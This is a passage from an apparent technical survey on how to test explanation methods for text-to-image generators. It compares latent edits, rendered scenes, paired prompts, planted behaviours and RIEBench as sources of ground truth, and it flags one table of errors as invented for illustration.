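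| GPT-Image-1 | 0.539 | 0.043 | 0.316 | 0.013 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | 0.588 | 0.041 | 0.245 | 0.016 |
| Real pictures | | | | 0.031 |

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic is the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. For GPT-Image-1, at the importance value where this gap occurs, the share of scores below that value differs by about 32 percentage points between real and generated pictures. All three p-values were below 10⁻⁶, but the size of the statistic is more informative because a large sample can make even a small difference significant.

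With real concept pictures, removing the concept altogether lowered its importance by 0.031 on average. Switching to generated pictures changed the scores by about as much, 0.04. The comparison is rough because the 0.04 figure is based on absolute differences, while rises and falls can cancel out in the 0.031 average.

Some of the gap would probably also appear between two sets of real photographs. The generated pictures were more alike than the real ones, perhaps partly because the prompts came from fixed templates. Astolfi and colleagues conclude that generated pictures only partly reproduce the explanations obtained from real ones. A separate comparison is needed to test whether edited faces can stand in for faces that changed because of a prompt.

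### When the edit and the explanation share a representation

When the edit and the explanation both rely on CLIP or both use h-space, some of their agreement comes from what they share. The explanation method could score well on a smile edit by recognising that edit's direction in the shared space, even if it can't recognise smiles that arise in other ways.

CLIP has known weaknesses that could produce false agreement. *Text-to-Image Generation Via Energy-Based CLIP* (2024) made adversarial changes of at most 2/255 of the pixel range to unedited pictures and to pure noise. CLIP then scored both as better matches for the editing prompt than the output of a leading image editor. The danger is smaller with a latent direction, because it has much less freedom than a change to individual pixels, especially if it has to work on many faces. But a CLIP-based explanation would not reveal the problem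 if it occurred.

The reply to this objection is to take edits from one space and explanations from another. Running both combinations would also show how much sharing matters. The average errors here are invented:

| Source of the edits | CLIP-based explanation | Explanation without CLIP |
|---|---|---|
| Direction found with CLIP | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Direction fitted to human labels | 0.7 | 0.5 |

The CLIP-based method performs best only when the edits also come from CLIP. The second row is a fairer basis for a claim about ordinary smiles.

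Complete separation is difficult, though. Stable Diffusion 1.5 encodes its prompts with CLIP's text encoder, so CLIP influences the pictures even if the experimenter never uses it to find a direction. Two separate networks trained on similar photographs can also make the same mistakes. Human ratings of the final pictures are the best protection, at least for claims about what viewers can see.

### Missing attributes and unrealistic pictures

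Testers tend to choose attributes with clean directions, and these may also be the easiest to explain. Suppose a tester tries 20 attributes, keeps the 8 with acceptable directions, and finds that a method identifies 90% of those edits correctly. If each attribute counts equally, the method's accuracy over all 20 could be anywhere from 36% to 96%, depending on how it performs on the 12 rejected attributes. The tester should therefore publish the rejected attributes and the reason for each rejection. The method's accuracy on them would still be unknown, but readers would have reason not to treat 90% as a general figure.

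Another objection is that large edits take the generator outside its normal range. Similarly, *How to train your model organism* (2026) warns that tests of interpretability tools on language models damaged by narrow training may not generalise.

Testers can respond by checking realism separately at every scale, with raters or with FID. They can also train a classifier to distinguish edited pictures from ordinary ones with the same measured smile. Accuracy near 50% would mean the classifier found no other sign of editing, while 90% would mean the edits leave traces an explanation method could exploit.

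However, a word like "grandfather" can change a picture far more than any edit that passes the check. Dropping the unrealistic scales would therefore leave the method with no test results for changes of that size.

### Why the generator made the change

Three identical pictures of an old man could have different causes. He might look old because of the word "grandfather" in the prompt, the starting noise, or a latent edit with α = 2. An explanation method that looks only at the pictures has to give the same report for all three. It could get a perfect score on latent edits without distinguishing between the causes.

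The test therefore supports claims about outputs, such as "the man is older by 2 units". To support a claim about how the generator works, researchers also have to intervene, during an ordinary change, on the internal features that the explanation names.

Suppose an explanation attributes the ageing effect of "grandfather" to a feature whose activity rises from 1 to 4 when the word is present. The tester generates the picture again with the word but holds the feature at 1. If measured ageing falls from 2 to 0.5, the feature seems to account for three quarters of the effect. If it stays at 2, either the explanation is wrong or another part of the network has compensated, which researchers have seen happen in language models.

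Even this kind of intervention can mislead. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, found that changing a language model's activations along a direction can have the expected effect through a pathway that the model doesn't normally use. A simplified example with two numbers shows how:

- The activation is (0, 0) for "man" and (2, 0) for "grandfather".
- Nothing later in the network uses the first number.
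- The second number affects age, but it is 0 for both prompts, so the ageing must come from somewhere else.
- A researcher proposes the diagonal direction (1, 1)/√2 as the age feature and holds the "grandfather" activation at the "man" value along it. The activation becomes (1, −1).
- The second number is now −1, which makes the face younger and cancels the ageing.

Neither of the diagonal's two parts contributes to the ageing in normal use, although the diagonal looks like its cause. Removing the unused first number exposes the error. Both prompts have the value 0 along the remaining direction, (0, 1), so holding it at 0 changes nothing.

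Makelov and colleagues also found a direction that passed further checks, so they don't reject such interventions altogether. Their evidence comes from language models, but the risk applies to latent edits too. For example, adding αd might age a face through a pathway that no prompt activates.

### Other sources of ground truth

Rendered scenes give the most exact control. In FunnyBirds, a set of synthetic bird pictures, an experimenter can remove a wing and see how a classifier's output changes. If the probability of the correct species falls from 0.9 to 0.6, the wing's importance is 0.3. Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026), in *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, extended this approach to other kinds of data. They note that removing something from a natural photograph usually requires filling the gap with an estimate, which can introduce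 artefacts.

As with the synthetic data discussed earlier, the model may not use the features the designer intended, a risk *AttributionLab* (2023) also raises. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (2026) tries to reduce this risk by placing simple shapes on busy *Where's Waldo?* backgrounds, so that the shape should be the only useful clue. All three works concern classifiers. For generators, rendered scenes can show whether a method measures position or size accurately, but the pictures don't come from the generator being explained.

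A behaviour planted in the generator itself has a known cause. *BlackMirror* (2026) studies generators that draw, say, a cat instead of a dog when the prompt contains a hidden trigger. *Evaluating Data Attribution for Text-to-Image Models* (2023) fine-tunes a generator on one or a few example images, then checks whether an attribution method can pick those images out from other training images. That task is close to explaining a fine-tuning run. *Data Attribution for Text-to-Image Models by Unlearning Synthesized Images* (2024) uses the same benchmark but cautions that the results may not generalise well to larger training sets.

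Image sets collected from matched descriptions differ in more natural ways. *Describing Differences in Image Sets with Natural Language* (Dunlap, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) presents a benchmark of 187 pairs of image sets. For 150 of the pairs, GPT-4 wrote two sentences, and the researchers collected 100 web images for each sentence. One pair of sentences described people practising yoga in the mountains and people meditating there. On the hardest pairs, the first answer from the researchers' best method scored 61%, with half marks for partial matches, and the best of its first five answers scored 80%.

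Dunlap and colleagues then used the method to compare two versions of Stable Diffusion, where nobody knew the true difference. This relies on the same inference as a test with latent edits. GPT-4 both proposed the benchmark's differences and graded the answers, so the benchmark is vulnerable to the shared-representation problem, although GPT-4's grades had a correlation of 0.80 with human grades.

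RIEBench, by Surkov, Wendler and colleagues (2024), in *One-Step is Enough*, comes closest to connecting a prompt change with internal features. It takes its prompts from PIE-Bench, an image-editing benchmark of 700 images that *Direct Inversion* (2023) introduced. The generator is SDXL Turbo, a fast diffusion model, and the features come from sparse autoencoders. The procedure is roughly as follows:

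1. Generate two pictures from the same noise with prompts that differ in one respect, such as "a cute little pig with big eyes" and the same prompt with "bunny".
2. Mark the pig and the bunny with a segmentation network.
3. Rank the features by how much larger their share of the activity is in the pig than in the bunny.
4. Generate the bunny again, adding pig features and subtracting bunny features.
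5. Measure the perceptual distance from the original bunny and, with CLIP, the match to the pig prompt.

In eight of nine edit categories, the autoencoder features gave a better match for the same amount of visual change than individual neurons or a simple transfer of activations did. The exception was deleting objects, where the object often moved elsewhere in the picture.

Surkov and colleagues tried up to 50 examples per category and kept those with correct pictures and masks, from 20 for pose changes to 47 for style changes. The results are therefore weaker evidence about poses than about styles. The benchmark also has no correct amount of "pig" to score an explanation against, and it depends on CLIP to measure success.

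| Ground truth | What it controls | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Latent edits | The direction, sign and size of an internal change | An ordinary cause |
| Rendered scenes | The objects and their properties | The behaviour of the generator in question |
| Paired prompts | The wording and the starting noise | A known list of visual changes and their sizes |
| Planted behaviour | The trigger or the training examples | A graded size, and assurance that natural behaviour is as easy to find |
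| RIEBench | The wording, the noise and the features transferred | A correct amount for each attribute, and a measure independent of CLIP |

Paired prompts could test whether success on latent edits carries over to ordinary generation. A tester would score several explanation methods on latent edits, then on pairs of images generated with the same seed from prompts such as "a man" and "a grandfather". For the prompt pairs, human ratings of every listed attribute would serve as the truth. If latent edits are a good guide, the methods should rank in a similar order on both tests. With five methods, a random order would be identical 1 time in 120 and within one swap of neighbours 5 times in 120. Agreement that close would be fairly good evidence that success carries over for those methods and that kind of prompt, but no published study seems to have made the comparison.
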